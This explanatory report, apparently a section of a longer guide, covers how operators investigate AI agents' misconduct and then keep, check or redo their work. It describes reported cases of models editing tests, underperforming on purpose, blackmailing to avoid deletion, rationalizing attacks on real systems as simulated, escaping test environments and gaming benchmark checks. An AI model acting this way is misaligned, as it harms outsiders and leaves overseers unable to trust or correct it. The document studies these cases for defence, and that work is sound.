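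If people can read all 360 flagged runs, the company doesn't need to know the specificity. It can divide the number of bad runs they find, 123, by the sensitivity, 0.80, which again gives a total of about 154. This total still depends on the estimate of sensitivity, which may be accurate for edited tests but much too high for subtle sabotage.

### Making AI reviewers more reliable

Cases planted to measure a reviewer's sensitivity have to fit the rest of the transcript. When Li and colleagues inserted cheating commands into honest runs, they also changed later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the disagreements. An operator that plants cases this way should keep the altered copies separate from the evidence and record which runs it changed.

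Planted cases can be too easy to find. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs by changing the record of which step relied on which, and found that a simple check could identify the altered records perfectly without any understanding of the fault. The company should try a similar check on its own planted cases before it trusts a high score on them.

Using reviewers from several developers reduces the risk that a model will excuse its own behavior. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favor their own output or that of similar models. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) compared three models on the same reviewing job and found that the choice of model can matter in other ways too. Operators should therefore retest the whole setup whenever they change the model.

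It also has to decide what to do when reviewers disagree. If two independent reviewers each catch 80% of bad runs and wrongly flag 2% of good ones, the options are:

| Rule | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a run only if both do | 64% | 0.04% |
| Flag a run if either does | 96% | 3.96% |

For possible sabotage in the payment code, the second rule is probably worth the extra reading. Real reviewers share some blind spots, even when different companies built them, so both rules will perform worse than they do in the table.

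A company can search transcripts both with and without the agent's reasoning, and it can also have a reviewer look at tool results one at a time. Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from an incident involving that model, without the earlier transcript. The copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real than the model had been during the run. AISI reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, so searches that depend on written reasoning may become less useful.

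People still have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged runs without knowing what the AI decided. Dubois and colleagues recommend that these checkers also not know what result the researchers expect, and that several people judge any case that calls for interpretation. People won't always agree. When Deshpande and colleagues had three software engineers decide whether transcripts contained cheating, the engineers' agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

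Reading only the passages that an AI selected is a weaker check than reading whole transcripts. METR's investigators found such excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context, and their AI analysts' reports ran to well over a thousand pages and were often hard to follow. The billing company's transcripts are short enough that two people could each read the same 50 in full, at about five hours per transcript, before seeing any AI verdict. That would take 500 hours in total, so the company might do it only for runs that changed the payment code.

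## How can deliberate misconduct be told apart from error?

Even if the reviewers confirm that the agent in the rounding run changed a correct test, they still don't know why. In 900 of the company's 12,000 runs, the standing instructions include the line "keep the tests in step with the code". If the agent took that line as permission to change expected values, the reviewers should concentrate on those 900 runs, and a clearer instruction would probably prevent more cases. If the agent edits tests whenever that is the quickest way to pass, any of the 12,000 runs could be affected, and rewording the line will do little to prevent more cases.

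Model forensics is the investigation of why a model did something harmful or forbidden. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for developing it as a field. The paper calls a bad act misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the model did harm without realizing it.

### Alarming acts with harmless explanations

In one of the ten cases in the essay, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic found that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, and that its training had taught it to ignore such attacks. Without that finding, the model would appear to have lied to protect its maker. In another case, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a math test after reading documentation about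 what would happen if it scored too well. It had often interpreted the documentation as an instruction to underperform.

Some of the explanations are less complete. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a test in which it faced deletion. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, the rate fell to 18%. The instruction clearly mattered, but 18% is still a high rate. Kimi K2 Thinking, when asked to write a prompt that would make another model better at math in general, often copied in the answers to the practice problems. It stopped when the scaffold made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the copying to poor judgment, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself.

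The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so an operator can't use them to estimate what share of alarming acts are innocent. But they show that the obvious reading of a transcript can be wrong.

### Checking what each explanation predicts

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the essay, studies six environments in which agents do worrying things. Its investigators propose possible explanations, usually from reading the chain of thought, and then test the predictions that follow from each one.

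In one simple coding task, Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up a program that checks code for certain errors before anyone can save a change to the project, and then save a small file. The project already had many such errors, so the checker blocked the file. In 13% of runs, Kimi got around the checker in a way its instructions prohibited, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

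Kimi used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. The investigators also described the situation in the third person. If Kimi had misunderstood the job, they would have expected it to say sometimes that the errors didn't need fixing, but it never did. They concluded that the workaround was intentional.

They then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, to test whether it would hide what it had done. Kimi chose the narrower review no more often after a workaround than after honest work. They found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warn that Kimi may have suspected a test, found the choice confusing or been unwilling to cover up. An agent can also break a rule knowingly and make no effort to hide it, so this test is better at detecting concealment than at detecting whether the agent knew it was breaking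 a rule.

The billing company could run a similar experiment by repeating the rounding task 50 times with the line about keeping tests in step and 50 times without it. If the agent edits the test in 20 runs with the line and in none without it, the line is probably a large part of the cause. If it edits the test in about 20 runs either way, the line probably isn't the cause.

### What Claude Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings

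The most detailed public investigation of an agent's motives is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own past tests, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI.

On July 30, Anthropic said that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were simulated. For Mythos 5, the evidence was its chain of thought. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the internet was simulated because it didn't recognize the issuers of the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the system clocks gave the year as 2026.

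By August 31, Anthropic was describing the problem as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, it withdrew its July interpretation, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said it believed.

The chain of thought is still the natural place to start because it suggests which explanations to test. But models don't write down everything that affects their actions, and a stated reason may be an excuse. Anthropic therefore checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence it had dismissed. Copies of the model that saw each tool result on its own judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only three results, about 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation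 and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original could stay silent. But even among the results it did judge, the original called only about 1.5% real. The original also had a reason for doubt that the copies lacked. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and security exercises often contain realistic details. The gap shows that the context changed how the model interpreted the evidence, but Anthropic needed other methods to tell whether the model was misled or making excuses.

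### Asking the model at a chosen point

Investigators can cut a transcript off at any action, add a question as if a person had interrupted, and record the model's answer. They can repeat this at many points to see how the answers change.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might cause harm.

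Other answers raise doubts about Mythos 5's sincerity. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases under ordinary questioning and in 27% when investigators described the answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that a lazy hedge and lowered it to at most 2%.

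Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believes. The model may also have had no settled belief to report, because, according to the essay, a model can represent one thing at one point in a text and something incompatible at another.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. A model often responds differently to "What's going on?" than to a question about whether it is connected to the real internet. Reviewers should choose several wordings before they see any answers and use the same ones at every point. Changes between points are more informative than any single answer. They are also more reliable than the absolute percentages, because AI graders sorted the answers and Anthropic could not check them all by hand.

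### Changing one piece of evidence

Resampling doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript, changing one thing each time:

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did next |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | Said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside its test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
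| Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated way to upload it |
| Added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, as the last message | Stopped immediately in 90% of replays |
| Added the same reminder one, two or three turns earlier | Stopped in 55%, 45% and 40% of replays |

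The first result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account. If the attack seemed acceptable to the model only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it more careful. Instead, the model became more likely to mention the danger and went ahead about as often. In one replay, it noted that PyPI looked real and added, "proceeding regardless".

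But a model that didn't care at all about harming real systems would have ignored the plain notice too. The results fit a model that continues with its plan as long as it can find some way to see it as acceptable. Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and it found no sign that the model was pursuing any goal other than the exercise.

The results with the reminder suggest that the model's own recent actions also made it more likely to continue. No replays stopped without a reminder, and the share that stopped with one fell by more than half after three more turns of the model's own work. Reviewers shouldn't assume that an instruction at the start of a long run still had much effect hundreds of actions later.

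Anthropic raises several objections to its own replays. The transcripts were edited and another model simulated the tool results, so the replays can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. They also start midway, so the model may simply be continuing harmful behavior already in the transcript. The replays can show how Mythos 5 tends to act from that point, but not how often it would get there.

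To address this, Anthropic also ran new exercises from the beginning, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. These runs have a different weakness, because in every harmful one the model treated the systems or people as fake in some way, and this time they were fake.

### Looking inside the model

A company that has the weights can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model expressed no doubt in the surrounding text.

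The model had called its actions harmless in 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, and the same tool found signs of rationalization in 103 of them. For instance, it described the model as "building a justification for continuing" in some answers. But in those answers the model was writing out an argument that it was in a simulation, so the description may only summarize the text.

The tool can also make things up. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more, mostly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. An operator shouldn't accuse or clear an agent based on activations alone, and a company that rents its model usually can't examine them.

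### Similar break-ins, different causes

Anthropic applied the same methods to the other incidents from the same supplier's exercises and found different causes. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, knew that the company was real. When asked whether it was authorized to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had authorized it and whether that authorization covered a real company's live system, it always admitted that it had no authorization.

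Replays confirmed that authorization was the deciding factor. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% when investigators added a record showing that the business was years old. The rate fell to 23% when one of the company's systems displayed a banner forbidding access, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. The rate fell to zero when an operator's note prohibited access. A reviewer of Opus 4.7's work might therefore start with runs whose instructions didn't say which systems were in scope.

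The internal research model stopped attacking when it recognized a real company's name. In July, Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately. But when Anthropic resampled the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The original run was probably lucky, and it would have been a serious mistake for a reviewer to clear the model's other runs because it had once stopped on its own.

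The research model also had no easy way to quit. In further replays, the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Reviewers could therefore start with past runs in which the target was down and the agent had no way to quit.

In simulated software and data engineering tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its test environment in 59% of runs when it couldn't finish the task otherwise. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should look beyond security exercises.

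### The UK institute's replays

The UK institute, AISI, ran one security exercise 122 times with several models, and its *Incident Report* says that an agent took unsanctioned action against outsiders in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

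AISI was more cautious about motive than Anthropic had been in July. In early August, AISI researchers said they weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from a summary written just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, one of those a scaffold has a model write when a conversation grows too long. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer had turned up only through a keyword search, was outside the authorized targets, and was a real person whom the attack would affect. For each number of clarifications, they ran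 25 replays from the edited summary, each up to 50 turns long, with no internet access and simulated tool results. Separately, they asked the model about the same situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in three of 25. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

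The edited summary ruled out the attack on the maintainer but still listed it among the next steps. The researchers add that an operator would usually put limits on scope in the main instructions, not in a summary. These replays are therefore better evidence that Mythos 5 sticks to a plan than that it ignores its operator.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

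The researchers also examined the reasons that models gave for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. All of these supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for Anthropic's coding tool, which many human programmers use. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

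That pattern is useful to reviewers because honest confusion should sometimes lead an agent to the inconvenient answer. At the billing company, reviewers could collect every run in which the agent misjudged whether a test was correct. If the agent's mistakes nearly always let it pass, confusion is a less likely explanation. The reviewers would have to look equally hard for errors in the other direction. In AISI's case, the maintainer was human, so a bad argument for that conclusion would have been easier to overlook.

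To see whether the incident was isolated, the researchers built 100 other simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. An operator that tests its agent after an incident faces the same problem, because a clean result is weaker evidence if the agent recognized the test.

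### When nobody can run the model again

Reviewers often can't run the original model because its provider has retired it or, as with OpenAI's model from the Hugging Face attack, its developer has blocked access to it. Replaying the transcript with a similar model can be misleading, as Anthropic's results show. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back on the next turn in only about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 held back every time. But at a key point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back.

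A large set of old runs can partly make up for this, because conditions already vary among them. Suppose the billing company's agent wrongly changed a test in 27 of the 900 runs with the ambiguous line and in 11 of the other 11,100. Those rates, 3% and 0.1%, strongly suggest that the line was part of the cause. But nobody assigned the line at random. If the team that used it also had the hardest tasks, reviewers should compare runs of similar difficulty within that team. The 11 other cases would still need an explanation.

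Without replays, the reviewers can report what the agent did, what information it had and what reasons it wrote down. They can say that the agent opened the rounding policy and then changed a correct test. They shouldn't say that it knew the test was correct, or treat its written reasons as proof that it sincerely believed the test was wrong. If several explanations still fit, the reviewers should list them and say what evidence would have distinguished between them.

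### When the motive can stay undecided

Replays and follow-up questions take a lot of skilled work, and the results don't always affect what the company does. The engineers have to restore the test and fix the rounding function whether the agent misread its instructions or cheated. Many safeguards are also needed in either case. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, so AISI would have needed to tighten its own environments regardless of what its researchers concluded about Mythos 5.

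Before investigating, the company can write down what it would do if the act was a mistake and what it would do if it was deliberate. If the two lists are the same, it can record the motive as undetermined and move on. The lists will usually differ if the company hopes to review only the 900 runs with the ambiguous line, or to keep using the model with clearer instructions, because either plan makes sense only if the act was a misunderstanding. If the company can't tell from the evidence whether it was, it should also search the other 11,100 runs, at least by machine, and keep the agent away from the payment code.

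## What should happen to the code, results and data the agent produced?

An engineer can test the rounding function by comparing its answers with the rounding policy, even without a transcript or knowing why the agent edited the test. For old runs whose records are missing or doubtful, the output may be the best evidence left.

Checking only the output has limits. A correct function doesn't prove that the agent behaved well while writing it, since the agent could have copied a customer list along the way. Some outputs also can't be verified on their own. If the agent reported that a new forecasting method cut errors by a quarter, reviewers would need the data and code to tell whether that is true.

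For each piece of work, the company can keep it as it is, check it again, or withdraw it and have someone redo it.

### Keep, check or redo

Suppose a change to the payment code has a 2% chance of containing a defect that would cost $500,000. A check costs $1,500 and catches 80% of such defects. Redoing the work costs $12,000. The expected costs are:

- keep: 0.02 × 500,000 = $10,000
- check: 1,500 + 0.02 × 0.20 × 500,000 = $3,500
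- redo: $12,000

Checking is the cheapest choice, but if the chance of a defect is 20%, redoing the work is cheaper. Redoing still costs $12,000, while checking costs $21,500 and keeping the work costs $100,000 in expectation.

The company needs only a rough estimate of the chance of a defect. With these costs, keeping the work is cheapest below about 0.4%, checking it is cheapest between 0.4% and 10.5%, and redoing it is cheapest above that. If the check catches only 40% of defects, redoing becomes the better choice at 3.5%. Subtle sabotage is harder to catch than a copied answer, so it justifies redoing work at a lower level of suspicion.

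The calculation assumes that the redone work is sound. If the company gives the job back to the same agent, the new version may have the same 20% chance of a defect, in which case the company will have spent $12,000 without reducing its risk. Someone else, or at least a different model, should redo the work, and the new version needs a check too. The calculation also leaves out the cost of repairing any defects the check finds. Adding $12,000 for each defect found would raise the cost of checking by only $192 in the first case and $1,920 in the second.

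The chance of a defect differs from the chance of misconduct, because an agent that edited a test may still have written correct code, and a run without misconduct can contain a bug. The company can estimate the chance of a defect directly by testing the outputs of a random sample of runs.

It also has to decide whether to use the work while waiting for the check. Setting aside a doubtful report does little harm, but removing a security fix reopens the vulnerability it closed.

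### The Linux kernel's re-review

Volunteers and companies maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by submitting changes called patches. A specialist reviews each patch, and an accepted one becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to submit deliberately flawed patches and test whether reviewers would notice. When more poor patches arrived from the university in April 2021, the kernel's developers suspected a second experiment.

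On April 21, senior maintainer Kroah-Hartman (2021) proposed in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* to revert, or undo, 190 commits from university addresses, and listed another 68 that needed manual review. Other developers had already reverted or fixed some of the 68, which Kroah-Hartman took as proof that the university's submissions were "almost universally wrong".

Most of them were right. Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021), in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, give the results for 435 commits:

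| Result of the re-review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| In need of repair | 39 |
| Already repaired or reverted | 25 |
| No longer relevant, for example because the code was gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

So 80% of the commits were correct. Kroah-Hartman had generalized from commits that stood out because someone had already found a fault in them, much as a company might judge 12,000 runs by the one a customer complained about.

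The re-review found no successful sabotage. The researchers had sent five patches under false names, one of which was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account. Three of the other four were flawed, and maintainers rejected or ignored them. Maintainers accepted the fourth, but its author had misunderstood the code and accidentally written a valid change. Developers still removed it because of the false name, and it is one of the 39. The rest of the faulty commits appear to have been honest mistakes. An LWN article quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* attributes the poor patches of April 2021 to an experimental bug-finding tool.

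About 15% of the 435 commits were faulty when the project accepted them. Nobody re-reviewed a similar set of commits from other contributors, so this figure doesn't show whether the university's work was worse than average.

The developers didn't revert everything. Doing so would have removed about nine sound changes for each one that needed repair. On April 22, Ts'o (2021), another kernel developer, wrote that the 190 reverts were going through the normal review process and that reviewers were asking to keep quite a few of the original changes. Kroah-Hartman dropped the revert when a change proved sound. The final series, *"Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review*, has 7 plain reverts and 31 pairs that each undo a faulty commit and then fix the original problem properly. An operator can also pair reverts with proper fixes, since even a badly written fix usually addresses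 a real bug.

The work took a month and many people. Kroah-Hartman, the maintainer, thanks more than 80 developers in *Char/Misc driver fixes for 5.13-rc3* (2021), a May 20 message submitting the repairs. Spending half an hour on each of the 435 commits would have taken one person nearly 220 hours, not counting the time to write repairs.

In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader objected to the cautious approach, arguing that a project should immediately revert everything suspicious, "even by association", and warn its users. Another replied that nobody can blindly revert 400 patches. Leaving the code in place did little harm in this case because no deliberate flaw had got in, but the developers couldn't be sure of that on April 21. A company in the same position could disable the few changes that might do the most damage and leave the rest running during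 the review.

The first list of commits was also incomplete, because it covered university email addresses and the deliberate patches had come from Gmail accounts. Mason and colleagues then added the researchers' other addresses. According to Cook (2021), the university knew of one address that was still missing, which belonged to a visiting student who had sent four patches. The project had accepted none of the four.

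### Where the comparison with an agent fails

The kernel's developers could ask the people responsible. The university identified the four deliberate patches and said that everything before August 9, 2020 was in good faith, and the developers could compare this with public emails. An agent, by contrast, may have no memory of its earlier runs, and its account of its own motives is weak evidence.

The commits also came from several people with different intentions, so one person's dishonesty was weak evidence about a colleague's work. An agent's runs share the same weights, so misbehavior in one run is stronger evidence about the others.

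The kernel commits were usually small changes in a public archive, and a specialist had already reviewed each one. At the billing company, an engineer may have accepted the agent's code because the tests passed. The company also has 12,000 runs to review, nearly 28 times the number of kernel commits, and probably fewer than 80 experts to read them.

The most important difference is that no planted flaw had survived the first review. The re-review therefore shows that experts can sort a few hundred honest changes in a month, but not how many hidden flaws they would have found.

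### Correcting published scores

When the agent's output is a test score, one cheat can make many results doubtful at once. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs) in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming platform. Sakana reported that some of these programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the same operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

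The error was found because Sakana had published the programs and outsiders ran them. *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces Sakana's statement crediting a reader, @main_horse, with finding that the system had cheated. The system exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysis had failed to confirm the claimed speeds.

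*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) shows how much loopholes can inflate results. The Sakana team ran a new system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a common test of GPU programming. The system's programs were on average 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch. When the team excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49, so more than three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. Some programs that exploited loopholes had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. These were new runs, so the figures don't correct the February results, but they suggest that a few programs with extreme speedups can dominate an average.

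In September 2025, a different kind of leak became known in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The project histories available to agents could contain later changes, including the fix the agent was supposed to write. The effect on scores may have been small, since Hamin and Edelman found only two cases in CAISI's logs where an agent succeeded this way. An operator can correct such a leak with little work by removing the later history, searching old transcripts for commands that read it, and rerunning only the tasks where those commands appear.

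How a tester treats the bad runs can matter as much as finding them. Suppose an agent passes eight of ten tasks, two of them by cheating:

| Treatment of the two cheats | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 80% |
| Leave those tasks out | 75% |
| Count them as failures | 60% |
| Close the loophole and rerun | 60% to 80% |

Excluding the tasks on which an agent cheated tends to inflate its score if it cheats on tasks it can't do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the agent might have passed honestly if the loophole had been closed. Rerunning the tasks without the loophole is best when the model is still available. In METR's 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest, depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts. Because the counting rule can change the result this much, testers should publish it with the score.

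*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) also uses Sakana's archive of about 30,000 programs as a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest program that the archive lists as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved to the next fastest, until one passed or none remained. The system therefore still got credit for its fastest legitimate program. But the researchers relied on Sakana's speed figures and didn't run the programs themselves, so their review would catch a cheat visible in the code but not a mistake in the original timing.

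### How to check the work again

Running the agent's own tests again proves little, because the agent may have changed them or written code to fit them. The most direct alternative is to use tests the agent never saw. For the rounding function, an engineer could generate random invoices, calculate the right totals from the policy, and compare them with the function's output. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the same idea to thousands of runs by scoring the agents' code on a set of tasks they had no access to.

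Hidden tests need variety. KernelBench tried each program on a single size and type of input, so a program could pass even if it failed on all others. Lange and colleagues' replacement varies the inputs and starting conditions. Running more tests also helps, up to a point. If a flaw affects one invoice in 1,000, testing 100 random invoices has less than a 10% chance of exposing it, and testing 3,000 has a 95% chance. A flaw that affects one particular customer would probably escape both samples. Hidden tests are therefore much better at exposing answers copied into the code than at finding deliberate sabotage.

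Many cheats pass ordinary tests. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a recheck of recent models' solutions on GSO, a benchmark for making software faster. An AI judge examined each solution several times and went with the majority verdict, and people checked hundreds of the solutions it flagged. On average, 30% of solutions were cheats, and 18% were cheats that passed the correctness tests, so relying on those tests alone would have left more than half of the cheats in the results.

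Reviewers should therefore read the code as well. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common tricks that are easy to see in the code, such as writing a GPU program but never calling it and using a simpler routine instead. The right combination of methods depends on the purpose. Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests, AI judges and alarms for edited test files, and found that some are suited to correcting scores and others to finding every cheat.

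Some results are physically impossible. If a GPU can read 3 terabytes of data per second, reading 3 gigabytes takes at least a thousandth of a second, so a reported time of a ten-thousandth must be wrong. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes a system that combines such limits with fixed rules and an AI judge, and turns the judge's most confident findings into new rules. In three programming competitions, cheating fell from 3.45% of 141,800 submissions to 0.37% of 40,998 after the organizers added the system. Those figures can include only the cheating that someone recognized. Because the new rules take little compute, a company reviewing past work can run each one over every old output.

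A stronger but more laborious check is independent reimplementation. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's code writes a second version from the same specification, and the company runs both on the same inputs. Any difference means that at least one version is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the agent and the second programmer were unlikely to make the same mistake, so another copy of the agent's model is a poor choice for writing the second version. Comparing the versions won't reveal an error in the specification, since both follow it. Reimplementation might take an hour for the rounding function, but for a whole payment system it would take about as much effort as redoing the work.

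Research results need a different approach because rerunning the agent's script will reproduce any flaw in it. The checker should start from a copy of the raw data that the agent couldn't alter, repeat the cleaning and analysis with new code, and run the experiment several times. Suppose the agent reported that its forecasting method cut the error rate from 4% to 3%. If five new runs give error rates between 3.8% and 4.1%, the company should withdraw the claim. Such a gap could arise without dishonesty, for example if the agent tried 20 settings and reported the one that happened to score best.

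Reviewers should check a sample of any data the agent labeled. If the agent sorted 50,000 customer complaints by subject, two people could each sort the same 200 without seeing its answers. Disagreement with the agent on 15% of them is much less worrying if the two people disagree with each other on 12%.

AI models can help with this checking, but they miss a lot in machine-learning code. Lange and colleagues built three AI reviewers to spot faulty GPU programs before running them, each tuned on 30 examples, half of them faulty. The reviewers judged 82% correctly for errors that stop a program from being built, 80% for memory errors and 73% for wrong numerical answers, where guessing would get 50%. With only 30 examples, the last figure could plausibly be from 54% to 88%. The nearest measurement for planted faults, rather than ordinary ones like these, comes from Li and colleagues' transcripts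 of AI research, in which the best model found 73% of cheating commands. A company that uses such a reviewer in the cost rule shouldn't assume that it catches 80% of subtle flaws.

### Tracing what others built on the work

Repairing the original work doesn't repair copies of it. When Kroah-Hartman reverted faulty commits, the patches carried tags so that older versions of Linux still in use would automatically drop the same commits. Mason and colleagues also searched the project's history for later commits that cited the suspect ones as the source of a bug, and found repairs that other people had already made.

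The billing company can start from its record of where each output went. The rounding function produced invoices, the invoices went into the accounts, and the accounts went into a sales forecast. At each step, someone should ask whether correct input would have changed the result. If the function undercharged 4,000 customers by a cent each, the invoices were wrong. But a $40 error wouldn't change a forecast rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, so the company can stop tracing the error there. If the agent had left some customers unbilled, the forecast might need redoing too.

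OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack includes a more dangerous example. In July 2026, one agent tampered with the package server so that a request for a trusted container image, the template from which a container starts, would return the agent's own version instead. It did this to get its assigned target to run that version, which would have let the agent complete the exercise. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the false image. That finding is less reassuring if the server didn't log every download. An operator whose logs have gaps should rebuild anything that might have used the image, since rebuilding a container usually takes little work.

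Outputs that leave the company are harder to trace. Sakana's archive was still in use as a standard of comparison a year after the cheating came to light. Lange and colleagues also released a collection of programs for others to train models on. Once someone else has trained a model on a flawed collection, the publisher can correct the collection and attach a warning, but it can't recall the model.

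### Models trained on the agent's runs

An agent's work can also change the agent. If an agent earned a reward by cheating during reinforcement learning, deleting the output does not undo the resulting change to its weights.

OpenAI found examples when it searched millions of past training and test runs after the attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. It wrote files into the place that held the library, obtained the original and copied it exactly. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools couldn't do, so it took full control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents earned a reward.

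The search also found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In one of those runs, agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their task. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

These trends are consistent with training having rewarded the behavior, but they don't prove it. The model was also becoming more capable, and might have found more opportunities for the behavior for that reason alone. OpenAI could test this by training another copy without the faulty tasks and comparing the two. Even without that experiment, the trends are a good reason to suspect later checkpoints more than early ones, and to suspect any model trained from those later checkpoints.

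OpenAI stopped training and using the derivative models as well as the original. An operator can apply the cost rule when deciding whether to keep, check or redo its own derivative models. Keeping a model means accepting whatever it inherited. Checking it means testing it in the situations where the original misbehaved, though the test may miss problems if the model recognizes it. Redoing it means returning to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared and training again without the faulty tasks. If the behavior increased gradually, there may be no clean checkpoint, so the operator would have to test several and choose the latest one that behaves acceptably.

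The risk to another model depends on how the agent contributed to it. A model trained further from the agent's weights starts with everything the agent learned. A model trained on the agent's answers (distillation) may have copied its habits, especially if those answers included examples of cheating. If the agent only sorted training data for the model, the main risk is that it sorted some of the data wrongly. OpenAI now plans to test models for misalignment even when it uses them only internally or as teachers for other models, and to filter AI-written training data more strictly.

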